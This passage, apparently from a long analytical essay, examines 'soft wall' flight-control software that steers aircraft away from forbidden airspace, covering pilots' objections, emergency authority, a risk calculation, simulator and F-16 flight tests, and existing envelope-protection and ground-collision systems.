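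Lee also distrusted an override from the ground. The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2006), in *Remote-Control Airplane Software*, had a similar worry about a European plan to fly hijacked airliners remotely, which might let someone hijack an aircraft without boarding it. But a link that can only switch off a wall is much less dangerous than one that can fly the aircraft. An attacker who broke into it could only remove the wall, leaving the airliner as it is today, and would still need an accomplice at the controls. If someone jammed the link, the wall would stay on. Lee may therefore have dismissed this option too quickly. The bigger difficulty is deciding whether to switch off the wall. An airliner flying at 130 m/s towards a wall 30 km away will reach it in less than four minutes, and a murderous pilot can invent an emergency that sounds real to a controller.

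In 2003 the FAA proposed rules for equipment that nobody on board could turn off, though it was a radio and not a flight control. The Rapid Response Team had asked for this transponder. A single action, such as lifting a guard and pressing a switch, would set the hijack code. After that, nobody on board could change the code or cut the power by any reasonable means, and only ground staff could reset the device. The FAA already knew of one false alarm with a similar system, in which ground staff activated it by accident, the crew took off without noticing, and two fighters escorted the airliner back.

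The agency withdrew the proposal four years later. The FAA's *Transponder Continuous Operation* (2007) reports that 126 of 146 comments opposed it. The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, expected crews to trigger the signal by accident and thought that their inability to turn it off would add to the danger. According to FlightGlobal's *Pilots may be reluctant to use emergency code says AEA*, the Association of European Airlines doubted that any crew would send a signal that could get their aircraft shot down. The FAA withdrew the proposal mainly because stronger cockpit doors had made the device unnecessary, so the episode doesn't show that regulators would reject anything without an off switch. Still, even a radio attracted this much opposition, and a soft wall would go further by steering the aircraft.

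### Why pilots objected

The pilots reporters interviewed disliked soft walls. Smith, the airline pilot who used a pseudonym, told Salon the idea made him shake his head and roll his eyes. Phaedra Hise, a private pilot who had written a book about an air crash, said that people whose lives are at stake don't want to be subject to electronics that might malfunction. Lee blamed some of the resistance on culture, and in *Force field to repel hijacked planes* he traced pilots' suspicion to a 2,000-year-old tradition of the ship's captain. His team predicted that pilots would be the hardest group to convince.

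Duane Woerth, then president of the Air Line Pilots Association, said in Voice of America's *Reseachers Developing High-Tech Measures Against Airliner Terror Attacks* that the crew must have a way to overcome a component's failure, because anyone who certifies the component has to assume it will fail at the worst time. His union represented 67,000 pilots at 47 US and Canadian airlines, according to Woerth (2001), in *Airline Security Improvements*. Lee replied that human beings are unreliable too, and that computers had made cars safer. This doesn't answer Woerth's argument, because even if a wall failed far less often than pilots do, an override would let pilots correct some of its failures.

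Woerth's rule has exceptions. A crew can do nothing about a broken wing spar, so engineers make spars strong enough that they almost never break. Lee could argue that engineers should make the wall just as reliable. But a spar only has to carry a load, while a wall depends on correct data about the aircraft's position, the shape of the zone and what the aircraft can still do after something has gone wrong.

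The union was also one of the few organisations that supported the transponder nobody could turn off. It asked the government to pay for the device, arguing that it served security rather than safety. This suggests the union could accept equipment its members couldn't control, at least when it only sent a signal and left the flying to them.

Boeing's Phantom Works answered pilots by comparing the soft wall with being shot at or commandeered from the ground, though it told Flight International that it still needed to gauge their reaction. The comparison is persuasive for a crew that has strayed towards the White House by mistake, since the wall would turn the aircraft before anyone had to decide whether to fire. It is less persuasive for an ordinary flight, which would also carry the system but has almost no chance of being shot down, so most pilots would instead compare the wall with the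 aircraft they already fly.

### Emergencies near a forbidden zone

US law gives the pilot the last word in an emergency. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* makes the pilot in command the final authority on the operation of the aircraft. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break any rule in that part of the code, including the ordinary ban on entering prohibited areas, as far as the emergency requires. Airline captains have broader emergency powers under the code's *Flight Operations*. They may take any action they consider necessary and depart from any FAA regulation, but they must explain themselves afterwards in a written report.

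A soft wall would physically prevent a captain from entering a forbidden zone in an emergency, even though the law allows it. Regulators could change the law, so this conflict alone is no reason to reject the wall. A better objection is that nobody on the ground can foresee every emergency, which is why the law lets the person who can see the problem act first and answer for it later. That arrangement works for pilots who expect to survive, but it does not restrain a suicidal one, which is the strongest point in Lee's favour.

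The law also makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight. If a soft wall turned an aircraft away from a city and into a hill, it would be unfair to hold the pilot responsible. Lawmakers would have to decide how to divide the blame between the manufacturer and the agency that drew the zone.

Lee answered the emergency objection by saying that no emergency justifies landing on Fifth Avenue. That is convincing about landing there, since a crash could kill many people on the ground and probably most of those on board. But a soft wall keeps aircraft out of a whole volume of air, and most pilots who enter restricted airspace don't intend to land there. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cited about 3,400 violations of restricted airspace between 12 September 2001 and the end of 2004, most of them by general aviation pilots, who mainly fly small private aircraft. According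 to Fox News, almost all were inadvertent. Some pilots had not checked the notices about restrictions, and a wall would help them. Others were trying to avoid bad weather, and a wall could push them back towards it to prevent a harmless crossing.

A forbidden zone can also interfere with an emergency landing outside it. In January 2009, a US Airways crew whose jet had lost thrust in both engines landed on the Hudson River beside Manhattan, and everyone on board survived. A wall along the Manhattan shore might have resisted their commands during the approach, or required a turn the jet was too low to make. Designers could leave the river out of the zone, but they would have to anticipate the need.

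Lee's example of software feeding fuel to a burning engine has a partial solution. Designers could let the wall control only how steeply the aircraft banks and how hard it pulls through the turn, as the F-16 software did, and leave the engines to the pilot. The wall would then have to act further from the forbidden airspace, in case a hostile pilot sped up during the turn, and the software would need another backup manoeuvre for an aircraft with an engine shut down.

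These examples also weaken Lee's claim that the pilot keeps every other freedom. He said in *Force field to repel hijacked planes* that the pilot would keep "fine-grain control", enough to avoid a collision with another aircraft. The pilot has that much control only while the software's share is small, because blending weakens an evasive climb along with everything else the pilot does. Whichever method the designers choose, the wall also restricts flight in legal airspace.

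### Who draws the zones

If pilots can't override the wall, the people who decide which airspace is forbidden have the last word, and they also decide whom the wall protects. After the 2001 attacks, the US government greatly expanded restricted airspace. The restricted areas Fox News listed were nuclear power plants, chemical storage areas, military facilities, the capital, any area where the president was travelling, and events such as the Super Bowl.

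Salon warned of a "reverse redlining", in which influential districts would get zones and poor ones would not. The term refers to US banks' refusal to lend in certain neighbourhoods, often poor or Black ones, which was known as redlining. A crippled airliner kept out of the protected districts would have to come down somewhere else, so the zones could move risk onto people who had less say in drawing them.

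An attacker could also use the map to find an unprotected target. Officials couldn't keep the zones secret, because pilots need to know where they can fly. Still, if officials protected the places where an attack would kill the most people, an attacker who went elsewhere would probably kill fewer. The wall would then save only the difference between the two death tolls.

The existing restrictions give some reason to doubt that officials would keep the map up to date. According to General Aviation News' *GAO criticizes FAA over pop-up TFRs* (2005), the FAA had no standard, documented way to review whether its temporary security restrictions were still needed. The Congressional Research Service described a dispute over the restrictions around Washington, which the administration wanted to make permanent and Congress pushed to ease for small aircraft. John Kirby, who managed Bay Bridge Airport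 near Washington, complained in AVweb's *Life In The ADIZ* that the rules had badly hurt his airport and the local community, and he wanted a part in future decisions. Pilots could cross those boundaries in an emergency, but a soft wall would enforce an outdated boundary until someone corrected the database.

Temporary zones cause a further difficulty because they change with the president's travel plans and the sites of wildfires. Lee's design needed no radio link, and airlines could load the latest map before each flight. But a zone created while the aircraft was in the air would need a link to the ground, and someone who could forge an update might erase a zone or draw one across an airport.

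### Locked doors as the cheaper remedy

Airlines could fit stronger cockpit doors much sooner than anyone could develop a soft wall. Boeing (2003) announced that it and two suppliers had designed, certified and delivered more than 4,300 doors in 18 months, in time for the US government's deadline of 9 April 2003. Doors also need no flight-control software, and Lee expected certifying that software to be the main expense of a soft wall.

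Nobody had a reliable estimate of what Soft Walls would cost. Estimates differed widely even for the transponder, a simpler device. The FAA put the cost of the transponder rule at $88.1 million over three years, while the airlines' trade association put it at $258.8 million, based on a survey. The FAA conceded that its estimate might be too low but said it could not verify the airlines' figure.

Cockpit doors also stop attacks that a soft wall around cities would not. In December 2000, a mentally ill student stormed the cockpit of a British Airways 747 carrying 400 passengers to Nairobi and tried to bring it down, according to Longreads' introduction to a New Statesman article (2025). He didn't need to hit a building, but he did need to reach the controls, and a strong, locked door could have kept him away from them.

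A cockpit door that keeps hijackers out can also shut out the people who might stop a murderous pilot, as the Germanwings crash showed. The main advantage of a soft wall over a door is therefore that it would protect against a pilot who wants to crash into a protected place. It would also be a second defence if a hijacker got through the door. But the better the doors work, the fewer hijackings the wall would have to stop, and the harder its own risks are to justify.

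### Counting expected deaths

A soft wall can make a fatal mistake by failing to stop a pilot who is wrong or malicious (a missed intervention) or by acting against a pilot who was right (a false intervention). Making the wall act earlier or push harder tends to reduce missed interventions but increase false ones. An off switch lets an honest pilot stop a false intervention, but it also lets a malicious pilot turn the wall off.

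Most of the pilots a wall turned back would have strayed by mistake. If every aircraft carried a wall and pilots kept straying at the rate implied by the GAO's figures, the software would turn back about 1,000 mistaken pilots a year. A wall with an off switch could still help nearly all of them, because they would usually have no reason to fight it. The case for leaving out the switch therefore depends almost entirely on the need to stop rare attackers.

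To compare the two kinds of mistake, multiply the number of deaths each would cause by its probability. Counting only deaths from attacks and false interventions, the wall saves lives on average if

f × D < a × (1 − m) × L

Here f is the chance per flight of a fatal false intervention, D is the number of people it kills, and a is the chance per flight of an attack that the wall is meant to stop. The wall misses a share m of those attacks and saves L lives when it stops one.

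Ed Badolato, a security consultant, told Salon in 2001 that the United States had 35,000 flights a day, which comes to 255.5 million in 20 years. The other inputs are invented. If the wall stops one attack in that time and saves 1,000 lives, and each fatal false intervention kills 150 people, then deaths equal lives saved at 6.7 fatal false interventions, or 2.6 in every 100 million flights.

That is one crashed airliner every three years. It is hard to imagine a regulator leaving such a device in service, even if the arithmetic came out slightly in its favour. The break-even rate also changes a great deal with the inputs:

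| Change to the starting inputs | Break-even rate per 100 million flights |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6 |
| The wall stops one attack every 5 years | 10.4 |
| The wall stops one attack every 100 years | 0.52 |
| Stopping an attack saves 3,000 lives | 7.8 |
| The attacker kills 700 people elsewhere, so the wall saves 300 | 0.78 |
| A fatal false intervention kills 300 people | 1.3 |
| Locked doors already stop nine in ten of the attacks | 0.26 |

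Regulators normally want any single failure that could destroy a large airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If an average flight lasts two hours, that is 0.2 failures per 100 million flights. The break-even rate, calculated from the starting inputs, is 13 times higher. A wall that just met the regulators' target would cause one fatal false intervention about every 39 years and would save far more people than it killed.

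Combining two of the less favourable inputs reverses the result. If doors already stop nine in ten attacks, and the remaining attackers move to targets where they kill 700 people instead of 1,000, the break-even rate falls to 0.08. A wall that only just met the certification target would then kill more people than it saved. Nobody knows the inputs well enough to say which result is closer to reality.

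Meeting the target wouldn't settle the argument, because the target applies only to failures. A wall that works as designed can still kill people by keeping a pilot out of airspace needed in an emergency. No certification figure limits how often that happens. The risk depends on how many emergencies occur near the zones, and most of those would probably occur during climb and descent, so flight hours are a poor measure of it.

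Testing can't confirm such a low failure rate either, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Software certification relies on a strict development process rather than a measured probability of failure, which is why the most demanding standard, Level A, mattered so much to Honeywell.

### Why average reliability is not enough

The calculation treats attacks as random events, like worn parts breaking, but attackers choose their methods. If a wall stopped 99 out of 100 kinds of attack in a simulator, real attackers could look for the one that worked and use it every time. They might choose an aircraft without a wall or give the software a false position. Success in random tests is therefore weak evidence of how often the wall would stop someone who had studied it.

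Deterrence also makes the benefit hard to measure. If attackers believed the wall worked, they might never try to cross it, so a successful wall could look as useless as one nobody had needed. Investigators could count the aircraft lost to false interventions, but not the attacks that people had decided against.

Software faults can bring down many aircraft at once, a danger that an average crash rate may not show. Suppose one design causes isolated crashes at a rate of one every 40 years. Another has a fault in a date calculation, with a 1 in 200 chance of bringing down 100 airliners on the same day at some point in 20 years. Both designs have an expected loss of half an airliner over those 20 years, but the second could kill 15,000 people before anyone had time to ground the fleet. Some of those crews might save their aircraft if they had an off switch, but without one they could all be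 helpless. Having several computers on each aircraft would not help if they all ran the same code.

The average also leaves out who bears each risk. Most of the people a wall is meant to save are on the ground, while those on board face the danger of a false intervention. City residents never agreed to the risk of an airliner being used against them, but few passengers would expect, when they agreed to fly, that the aircraft's designer had already decided to sacrifice them if the choice was between them and people on the ground. The pilots' union thought the government should pay for security equipment, and public money could pay for a soft wall, but the passengers and crew would still bear the added risk.

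## Experiments in simulators and in flight

Experiments are needed to find out how often a soft wall would fail and how well it would hold up against a pilot trying to beat it. The proof covers a simplified aircraft, and a real one may respond differently. Researchers have tested walls of this kind in computer simulations, in a moving cockpit simulator with volunteers at the controls, and in flight. In the most demanding trial, a pilot in a fighter jet deliberately fought the software.

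### A light aircraft on a computer

Lee's project had a soft wall running in a simulator within about two years. *Soft Walls Implemented Through the Ptolemy II/Flight Simulator* (Ahmadi, 2003) describes a version built with Ptolemy II, modelling software from Lee's research group.

Engineers at Wichita State University then worked on a soft wall for small private aircraft. *Implementation of Automatic Airspace Avoidance in an Advanced Flight Control System* (Rokhsaz, Steck and Gunbatar, 2007) cites Lee's white paper and two later Berkeley reports, and describes tests of the engineers' design on a computer model of a light single-engine aircraft. Small aircraft were a useful place to start because general aviation pilots committed most of the airspace violations that the GAO counted.

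The model let the aircraft move along and rotate about all three axes, and it included wind. The software set the bank angle and airspeed, while a lower-level flight control system kept the turns coordinated, so the aircraft did not slip sideways. *Automatic airspace avoidance using advanced flight control system*, Yakup Gunbatar's master's thesis on the same design, covers six cases with one zone and one case with several. The paper covers four cases with one zone and one with several, so the two publications amount to one experiment. The aircraft approached the zones at various speeds and attitudes, with and without a crosswind. The software kept the aircraft out of the zones and left the pilot some control.

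Wind affects a slow aircraft more than a fast one. During a 90-degree turn, a 10 m/s wind blowing towards the zone carries an aircraft flying at 50 m/s about a third of a turn radius closer, but one flying at 130 m/s only about an eighth. The Wichita result is therefore some evidence that software can cope with wind. But when an aircraft flies straight at a zone, a crosswind pushes it sideways, while a tailwind would take away more of the room it needs to turn.

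Seven cases are also too few to show how often the wall would fail. The engineers chose each approach in advance, whereas a hostile pilot could change course after feeling the software resist. Only one case had several zones. Rokhsaz and colleagues thought the handover of control needed more work, and recommended a more sophisticated switching rule and an optimisation that would adjust several controls together.

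### Volunteers who tried to break in

A person at the controls can react to the wall and look for weaknesses in it. *Prohibited Volume Avoidance for Aircraft*, a thesis on preventing another attack like those of 11 September, tested this in a full-motion simulator, a cockpit on a moving platform that reproduces some of the forces of flight. Volunteers flew a representative aircraft model and tried to enter prohibited volumes, the thesis's term for no-fly zones.

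The design left the pilot in control until a trigger fired, then took over completely instead of blending its commands with the pilot's. It flew an escape path that it had calculated during the flight using a method called direct multiple shooting. The computer cuts the path into short pieces and guesses the aircraft's state at the start of each piece and the commands within it. It then adjusts the guesses until each piece ends where the next begins, the whole path stays clear of the zones, and no command exceeds what the aircraft can do.

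Unlike a fixed backup turn, a path calculated this way can use whatever room there is between zones. But the computer has to find an acceptable path before the aircraft runs out of room.

The timing of the takeover matters as much as the escape path. A trigger that fires too early takes control from pilots who were about to turn away, while one that fires too late may leave the aircraft no escape path. The thesis describes several triggers and recommends combining them for safety. After the takeover, a guidance rule kept the aircraft on the escape path with pitch, roll and yaw commands.

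The system worked well only if hard limits prevented extreme manoeuvres near the zones. This was because the controllers could follow an escape path accurately only from a certain range of starting states. An aircraft that reached the boundary in a very steep bank or dive might already be outside that range.

This condition matters because an attacker who expected resistance would try a violent manoeuvre. The designer can rule this out only by starting to restrict the pilot further from the zone, in legal airspace. A pilot near a zone would then lose the steepest turns and climbs, even when dodging another aircraft. The extra loss might be small on an airliner that already has envelope protection, since airline pilots rarely bank past 30 degrees.

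Volunteers trying to enter the forbidden airspace test the system better than a list of prepared approaches, but they are a weak substitute for an attacker, who could rehearse for months and share what worked. The simulator also could not show how an honest crew would react to losing control during a real emergency, because nobody in it was in danger. The thesis presents the system as a proof of concept that would need contributions from airlines and regulators before it could become a product, particularly because taking control from the pilot was so radical.

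### Honeywell's flights at a mountain

Honeywell had an aircraft flying by the end of 2003. Slashdot's *Automagic No-Fly-Zone Enforcement* (2004), a short notice on a technology news site, reported that ABC News had ridden along while Honeywell's prototype kept a Beechcraft from hitting a mountain. According to Pope, Honeywell flew its King Air, a twin-engine Beechcraft, from Paine Field in Washington State.

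Howard Glover of Honeywell told Warwick that an aircraft might be unable to climb over protected airspace and might have to find a way between obstacles. The system therefore steered vertically as well as horizontally, and took account of other restrictions and obstacles on the escape route.

During Honeywell's five-second wait between the alarm and the turn, a twin-engine aircraft flying at 110 m/s covers 550 m. A turn at 30 degrees of bank then carries it another 2.1 km forward. If it is flying straight at a vertical wall, the alarm has to sound at least 2.7 km away, and somewhat farther to allow for the roll into the turn.

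In the flights that journalists described, the obstacle was a mountain, although Honeywell had also put restricted airspace in the database. On the later A319 runs, the test pilot ignored the alarms but did not fight the autopilot. These flights are good evidence that an autopilot can rescue a crew that fails to react, but much weaker evidence that it can stop a crew that resists. A system that takes over only when the pilot does not respond might also be easy to defeat. If the software accepted any turn as a response, a hijacker could make a small turn each time the alarm sounded and then continue toward the forbidden airspace.

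Neither Warwick nor Pope reported whether the test pilots could disconnect the system. The pilots probably could, because it worked through the autopilot, which crews can normally switch off, and both reporters described overriding a pilot as a later development for fly-by-wire aircraft. Honeywell's immediate customers also had no wish to override the system. Pope reported that the company saw a large market in business aviation, where the system could prevent crashes into terrain and accidental flights into restricted airspace, such as that around nuclear power plants.

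### The F-16 tests

In September 2024, the blending software described earlier flew on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test new flight-control programs. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* reports five flights from Edwards Air Force Base in California between 9 and 20 September, covering 14 test points (planned trials under set conditions). The software's makers worked with the Air Force's Test Pilot School and told the pilot to try to exceed the limits.

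Andrew Singletary, the lead author, has an interest in the result because he is co-founder and chief executive of 3Laws, a company that turns this kind of research into commercial safety products. The Air Force's research office funded the work. The article includes recordings that show the software's weaknesses as well as its successes, so readers don't have to rely only on the authors' conclusions.

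The same approach had already worked on drones. In outdoor tests, one braked from more than 100 km/h without crossing a vertical boundary. Unlike a drone, a jet cannot stop and hover. Earlier studies of the theory on fixed-wing aircraft, such as *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, had used only simulation. Singletary and his co-authors believe they were the first to fly a controller based on the theory in a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

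On the VISTA, the pilot's stick commanded a pitch rate and a roll rate. The team converted the pitch rate into a load factor. The software then mixed the pilot's two commands with those of the backup turn and passed the result to the jet's existing control system, which moved the control surfaces. The team tuned the backup turn in simulation and adjusted it after pilots described how it felt. The article gives no pilot ratings, which would have helped because the case for a gradual wall depends partly on pilots finding it acceptable.

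The simplest test limited the load factor to between 0.2 g and 4 g. The software cut off any command outside these limits, much as envelope protection does, without any blending. The pilot pulled hard on the stick, commanding far more than 4 g. The measured load still went past the limits by fractions of a g, because the jet's response to a command was more complicated than the simple delay in the model. The team could have prevented this by leaving a margin below the limit or by modelling the response in more detail.

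The overshoot measures how wrong the model was, since the software used the same simple delays to predict the backup turn. The effect on position would usually be small. If a jet pulls an extra 0.3 g for half a second, its velocity changes by 1.5 m/s, which moves it 15 m over the next ten seconds if nothing corrects it. A wall can allow for an error of that size by starting to act slightly further out.

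### Pushing against the floor and ceiling

For the altitude test, the team set a floor at 18,700 feet and a ceiling at 22,700 feet, about 1.2 km apart. The pilot started just below 21,000 feet, climbed and tried to force the jet through the ceiling, then descended and tried to force it through the floor. Both limits held. The software's share of control dropped quickly when the pilot turned back, so the pilot was free to fly away from the limit. Its share never reached 100%, so the pilot always kept some control.

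The software can enforce a limit without taking over completely because its command and the pilot's can balance. If the pilot pushes the stick forward to ask for 0.2 g and the backup manoeuvre calls for 1.5 g, the mixture supplies the 1 g needed for level flight when the software's share is about 62%. The jet's path curves upwards if the share is larger and downwards if it is smaller. If the motion settled, the jet would fly level at the height that gives this share, a little above the floor.

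In the test, the pilot pushed against the floor for about 50 seconds, and the jet bounced gently up and down without quite settling. The software's share of control grew as the jet sank, which lifted it, then shrank as the jet rose, so the pilot's command sent it down again. Van Wijk and colleagues saw similar rocking in their simulation of an aircraft at a geofence, and the F-16 team cites the van Wijk group's improved mixing rule as an early attempt at a remedy.

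The team could also have reduced the bouncing by making the software's share of control rise more sharply near the limit, or by choosing a stronger backup manoeuvre. It did neither, because it gave high priority to leaving the pilot enough authority there. That suits a test pilot and would suit an honest airline pilot who needed room to manoeuvre, but it is a worse choice against a hijacker, who would have the same authority. Passengers may also tolerate bouncing less than a test pilot in a harness.

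Another weakness was that the software began to act relatively far above the floor, taking some control from the pilot in permitted airspace. The team thinks better backup manoeuvres or a different blending curve could reduce this. Neither the early resistance nor the bouncing let the jet through the floor, but both would matter to pilots deciding whether to accept the system.

### Flying at the fence

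The geofence test comes closest to Lee's proposal. The pilot flew directly at the fence, which was a straight vertical wall. About 25 seconds into the recording, the software's commands began to differ sharply from the pilot's, and the jet banked away. Roughly ten seconds later it was flying parallel to the fence. The pilot then tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards the restricted side, but the software's share of control stayed close to 100%, so the jet barely rolled and continued along the fence.

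The pilot had much less authority here than in the altitude test, and the limit held without the bouncing that the team reported near the floor. The comparison is imperfect, because the jet resisted the pilot in a different direction and through a different control. Still, the result fits the team's view that giving the backup manoeuvre more control would reduce the bouncing.

An airliner could not turn this quickly. The F-16 took about ten seconds to turn through 90 degrees, while an airliner at 130 m/s and 25 degrees of bank needs about 45 seconds. In another test the F-16 banked to 75 degrees. At the same speed, a level turn at 25 degrees of bank has eight times the radius of one at 75 degrees. The prediction for an airliner therefore has to stay accurate for several times as long, which gives errors from wind and the simplified model more time to build up. The F-16 result supports the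 method, but it is of little help in deciding how large an airliner's margin should be.

### Enforcing several limits at once

Limits on position, altitude and load are harder to enforce together, because the same wings provide the lift to turn and to stay up. At 60 degrees of bank, a jet needs 2 g to fly level. If it pulls 3 g, the vertical part of the lift is 1.5 times its weight, so it can raise its nose while turning. At 75 degrees, it needs 3.9 g just to fly level. A limit of 4 g then leaves almost nothing for a climb, and a jet sinking towards the altitude floor has to reduce its bank before it can pull up properly.

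The team first combined the fence with an altitude floor. The pilot flew at the fence with the nose about five degrees down, trying to reach both limits at about the same time. The software banked the jet to about 60 degrees, commanded between 1 and 3 g, and kept it clear of both limits. The pilot took over and ended the test about 40 seconds after the software began to intervene, for reasons the article does not give.

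A five-degree dive is mild. A jet flying at 200 m/s and pulling up at 2 g loses about 16 m before it levels off from five degrees, but about 550 m from 30 degrees. A steeper attack would therefore be a much harder test of the floor, especially if the jet also had to turn away from the fence.

In the next test, with all three limits in force, the pilot flew at the fence twice. The first time, the software banked the jet to 75 degrees and turned it parallel to the fence, then for about 30 seconds resisted the pilot's attempts to roll back. When the pilot chose to fly away, the software returned control. The pilot then banked 75 degrees the other way, turned hard at the fence again and lowered the nose. The software turned the jet away, but the pilot helped it stay above the floor by pulling up hard. The software allowed the pull-up but limited it to 4 g, which shows how a soft wall can let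 through the safe part of a pilot's command. Because the pilot pulled up, the test is weak evidence of whether the floor would have stopped a pilot who kept diving.

The longest run lasted ten minutes, during which the pilot repeatedly tried to break the limits. The jet never crossed the fence or the floor, even when the software had to roll it opposite to the pilot's command. The load again went slightly past its limits. Repeated attempts test the software better than a single pass because it has to return control after each attempt and be ready to take over again.

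In some of the tests, the aircraft lost speed rapidly. The team suggests limiting pitch and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) to prevent this. Slowing down tightens a turn, which helps the aircraft stay out of the zone, but also brings it closer to a stall. A fighter at 20,000 feet has the height and engine power to recover. An airliner turning away from a city at low altitude might have neither, so the system could keep it out of the zone and still cause it to crash.

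### What an attacker could try instead

The team says that the software succeeded at all 14 test points. The article's charts of six runs support this for the fence and the altitude limits, but less so for the load limits, which the jet exceeded in at least three of those runs. The team's statement is the only published evidence for any test points outside those six runs.

Even 14 real successes leave a lot of uncertainty. A system that failed against one attack in ten would still pass 14 independent tests nearly a quarter of the time. The tests were also not a random sample of attacks, because the team knew which limits the pilot would attack and prepared a backup manoeuvre for them. An attacker might instead try a steep dive at low speed, or weave at the point where the backup turn switches direction.

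The tests also relied on the aircraft's own measurements of its position and motion. None of the charted runs gave the software a false position, disabled an engine or created a zone too close for the jet to avoid. The software's model ignored wind, so the runs tested its handling of wind only if some happened to be blowing that day. The fence was a single line, and the most direct of these tests for several zones close together is the one case simulated in the Wichita thesis.

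The flights show that blending software can overpower a pilot who uses the ordinary controls in an F-16. The pilot could still take over, which was a sensible precaution for a test flight, but this meant the flights did not test the most disputed part of Lee's design, whether engineers can build such a system so that nobody on board can turn it off. The test pilot challenged the wall by moving the stick, while a hijacker could also look for a switch, pull a circuit breaker or shut down a computer.

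### The same software for AI pilots

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* also presents the software as a supervisor for AI pilots. The VISTA can fly under the control of an AI program, but a human was at the controls in every test the article reports. The mathematics is the same for human and AI pilots, because the software only needs a command to mix with the backup manoeuvre. But the simplified model may no longer be good enough, because an AI program might send faster or stranger sequences of commands than a person would, and the real jet might respond to them less like the model does.

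The paper nevertheless suggests that adding its software would let people test and deploy new control programs "without additional safety risks", on ground vehicles and legged robots as well as aircraft. The flight tests don't support such a broad claim. Each kind of machine would need its own model and backup manoeuvre, and both would need testing.

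## Systems in service that limit or replace the pilot

Airliners, fighters and small private aircraft already carry software that limits pilots or takes over from them. Some of it has been used in real emergencies, which provides evidence that the tests of soft walls could not. The systems differ in what triggers them, how much control they take and whether the pilot can override them.

| System | What sets it off | What it takes over | How the pilot can defeat it |
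|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus envelope limits | A command that would take the aircraft outside its flight envelope | The excess part of the command | Not by force, but by selecting a control mode with fewer limits |
| Boeing 777 envelope limits | The same | Nothing, but the controls get heavier | By pulling or pushing harder |
| Ground-collision avoidance in fighters | A predicted crash within seconds | All control, briefly | With an override |
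| Garmin Autoland | A button, or a long lack of pilot activity | The rest of the flight | By resuming manual control |
| NASA's Safeguard for drones | Crossing a boundary near a no-fly zone | Everything, because it disables the drone | No longer possible once the drone is disabled |

### Hard limits and heavy controls

In the normal mode of an Airbus fly-by-wire airliner, moving the sidestick forward or back commands a load factor, and moving it sideways commands a roll rate. The computers keep the aircraft within fixed limits. The load factor can't exceed 2.5 g however far the pilot pulls the stick, and the limit drops to 2 g when the crew extends the slats, which are panels on the front of the wing used for slow flight. The nose can't rise more than 30 degrees above the horizon or drop more than 15 degrees below it. Other limits cover speed, bank and angle of attack.

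Airbus argues that its flight control limits help pilots. A pilot avoiding another aircraft can immediately move the stick as far as it will go, without fear of stalling or breaking a wing. Without the limits, the pilot would have to approach 2.5 g gradually, by feel, and few airline pilots have ever experienced that load.

One of the Airbus protections also controls the engines. If the wing gets too close to a stall, the automatic throttle commands full take-off thrust, wherever the pilot has set the levers. The crew can then move the levers and disconnect it. Lee's worry about software that feeds fuel to an engine against the pilot's wishes therefore has some basis in existing aircraft, although his design would not let the crew override it.

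The dive limit in an Airbus's normal mode would make a soft wall easier to enforce, because the system would never have to level the aircraft off from a 30-degree dive. An airliner at 130 m/s that pulls up at 2 g loses about 230 m of height in levelling off from a dive that steep, compared with about 60 m from a 15-degree dive.

The computers on a Boeing 777 also calculate limits. Near a limit, motors make the controls heavier, but a pilot who keeps pulling can still exceed it. Boeing wants pilots to know that they are leaving the flight envelope and to decide for themselves whether to continue.

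Supporters of that approach can point to a China Airlines crew who recovered a Boeing 747 from a near-vertical dive in 1985 by pulling about 5.5 g, more than twice the aircraft's design limit. Airbus replied that its flight-control limits would have prevented the dive. Both arguments can be right, because a limit that prevents many dives could still be fatal in one it fails to prevent.

A soft wall combines the Boeing and Airbus designs. At first the pilot can overcome it, as with a Boeing limit. By the last point where the aircraft can still turn away from the forbidden airspace, the pilot can no longer overcome it, just as an Airbus pilot cannot pull 3 g.

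### When the sensors disagree

Airbus's limits depend on accurate measurements. Three separate units supply the flight computers with airspeed, angle of attack and the aircraft's attitude. If one unit differs from the other two, the computers can reject its readings. If only two units are left and their readings differ, the computers can't determine which unit is wrong, and a limit based on the faulty one could push the nose down in normal flight.

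The computers then drop to what Airbus calls alternate law. If two of the airflow units are lost, or the last two disagree, the computers stop limiting pitch, bank, speed and angle of attack. They still limit load factor, which makes sense because accelerometers can measure it without airflow data. After further failures the aircraft enters direct law, in which the stick moves the control surfaces directly and no protections remain. If direct law is also lost, the pilots can still work the rudder and tail trim through a mechanical backup. Boeing's 777 also loses its envelope protection when enough of the system fails.

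Airbus therefore gives the pilot more authority when the computers have less information. But pilots then lose the protections after something has already gone wrong, when they may need them most.

A soft wall without an off switch could not easily follow this rule. If it shut down whenever its position sources disagreed, an attacker could disable it by making them disagree, perhaps with the radio transmitter that Lee imagined in the cabin. If it stayed on, it might override an honest crew because of false data.

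The same dilemma arises with engine failures. When both engines of a twin-engine Airbus stop, the aircraft goes into alternate law. Designers could make a soft wall relax then too, which would help a crew gliding towards a river beside a city. But a hijacker could then shut down both engines and glide into the forbidden airspace, since an airliner with some height can glide for tens of kilometres.

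### Pulling a fighter out of a dive

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes much more control than an airliner's envelope limits, but only for a few seconds. It protects pilots who are about to fly a working aircraft into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The pilot may have passed out in a hard turn, lost track of which way is up, or been staring at a target.

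Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes software that runs in the background and predicts whether the jet is about to hit the ground, using the jet's position, a model of what the jet can do, and a stored map of the terrain. If the software predicts a crash, it waits until the last instant when recovery is still possible, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

The latest moment to act depends on how much height the recovery uses. Pulling out of a dive at a steady speed costs roughly

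height lost = V² (1 − cos γ) / ((n − 1) g)

where γ is the angle of the dive and n is the load factor. At 250 m/s in a 30-degree dive, a 5 g pull uses about 210 m and takes a little over three seconds. If the jet is upside down and needs two seconds to roll upright, it falls another 250 m first. The software has to add the two, which is why a jet in a bad attitude needs an earlier rescue than one that is merely diving.

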